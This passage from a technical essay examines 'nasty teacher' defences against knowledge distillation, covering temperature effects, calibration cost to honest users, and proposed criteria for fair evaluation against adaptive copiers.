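The spread depends on the temperature. For example, a nasty teacher with ten classes might give every dog photograph a logit of 10 for dog. Half of the photographs also get a logit of 7.35 for truck, the other half get 7.35 for ship, and all other logits are 0.

| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
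|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.045 | 0.119 | 0.081 | 0.015 | 0.004 |

At temperature 1 the peaks are low, so the two halves get similar outputs. Moderate softening raises the peaks and makes the halves easier to tell apart, but strong softening flattens all the outputs. A copier can search for a temperature between these extremes. Nasty training doesn't prevent this, because it rewards distance from the reference network, not similar outputs within a class.

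*Bayes Conditional Distribution Estimation for Knowledge Distillation Based on Conditional Mutual Information*, by the same researchers and a colleague, offers some separate support for the idea that this variation helps students. The researchers trained teachers to have more of it, to make them teach better.

But outputs can vary without carrying useful information. If you shuffled a nasty teacher's outputs for all the dog photographs among those photographs, the class average and spread would stay the same, but the outputs would no longer reveal anything about the individual images. Comparing students trained on the original and shuffled outputs would show how much of the variation is worth copying. Without such a test, the account explains why nasty teachers could be distillable but doesn't predict how distillable they are.

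### The cost to honest users

For a customer who uses only the top class, the harm is at most the drop in accuracy. The harm may be greater for a customer who relies on the probabilities, for instance if a program sends every image classified with less than 90% confidence to a human.

Ye and colleagues measured part of this cost with the expected calibration error. It sorts test images into groups by the classifier's confidence, then compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

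$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ of the n images are in group b. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the error was 9.42% with normal training and 16.47% with nasty training. Accuracy differed by only half a point, so a comparison of accuracies would have missed most of the damage. The label-smoothed network was worse still, at 21.48%, so the nasty network's calibration is poor but not outside the range of ordinary training methods.

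They don't report whether the nasty network was too confident or not confident enough. If its confidence was consistently off in one direction, it would average about 94% or about 61%, compared with an accuracy of 77%. A user with labelled images could correct much of this error by rescaling the logits, but rescaling can't fix an incorrect ranking of the wrong classes.

This result comes from one network on one dataset, and the calibration error covers only the confidence in the top class. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues report how often the correct class is among a nasty teacher's top five, or how plausible its second choice is. Those numbers would matter to anyone who shows users several suggestions, and would take minutes to compute from a trained network.

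### What would a fair test look like?

Ullah and Khojasteh propose that, at minimum, a defence should lower the copier's accuracy by more than one point for each point the owner gives up, since otherwise it is no better than releasing a worse model. The table applies this test to some of the original results. It shows the copier's loss relative to the accuracy they would have got from a normal teacher, first for a copier who keeps the distilled student and then for one who goes back to training on plain labels.

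| Dataset | Teacher → student | Owner's loss | Copier's loss, keeping the student | Copier's loss, using labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 → ResNet-18 | 0.57 | 1.98 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | 0.98 | 7.71 | 2.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNeXt-29 → ResNet-18 | 1.59 | 12.32 | 3.40 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNeXt-29 → ResNet-18 | 2.60 | 7.85 | 3.65 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNeXt-29 → ResNeXt-29 | 2.60 | 4.68 | 1.41 |

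Nasty training passes easily against a copier who keeps the student. Against a copier who uses labels, it passes only in the three middle rows. In the other two rows, the owner loses more than the copier. Smoothed labels would reduce the values in the last column further.

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) study the difference between those two columns in language models, where the copier trains on a teacher's written solutions to mathematics problems. They treat copying as a game in which the owner first chooses what to release and the copier then responds. Most tests assume a passive copier who weights every released example equally. When the copier gave more weight to more useful examples, the student's accuracy against leading defences was roughly 50% higher in relative terms. They regard this result as a lower bound because they deliberately used a weak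 form of adaptation. They recommend reporting what adaptive students learn together with the defence's running cost and the quality of the outputs.

The size of that effect may differ for image classifiers, but the owner of a nasty teacher also has to commit to a defense first.

A test also has to specify the copier's resources. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes a copier by the number of queries, the number of distinct inputs, and what the interface reveals. It sets no limit on computation on the copier's own machines, so the copier can train any number of students. Under this description, trying all seven methods in the 2025 re-test and keeping the best result counts as a single attack.

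The number of queries may limit copiers more than the published experiments suggest. If a copier randomly shifts or flips the images on each pass, as is common with CIFAR, it must query the teacher again for every altered image. Over 200 passes through 50,000 images, that is 10 million queries. Ullah and Khojasteh's copier queries the teacher only once per image, for a total of 50,000 queries. No one seems to have tested a nasty teacher under a limit like this, although it is closer to what a paying customer could afford.

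The baseline should be a student trained on the nasty teacher's top labels if the copier has no labels, and a label-smoothed student if it does. Both tests should also include several nasty teachers trained from different random starts and students of a normal teacher, and should measure the quality of the probabilities that honest users receive. The 2025 re-test comes closest, with seven methods and calibration measurements, but it covers only copiers who have all the labels.
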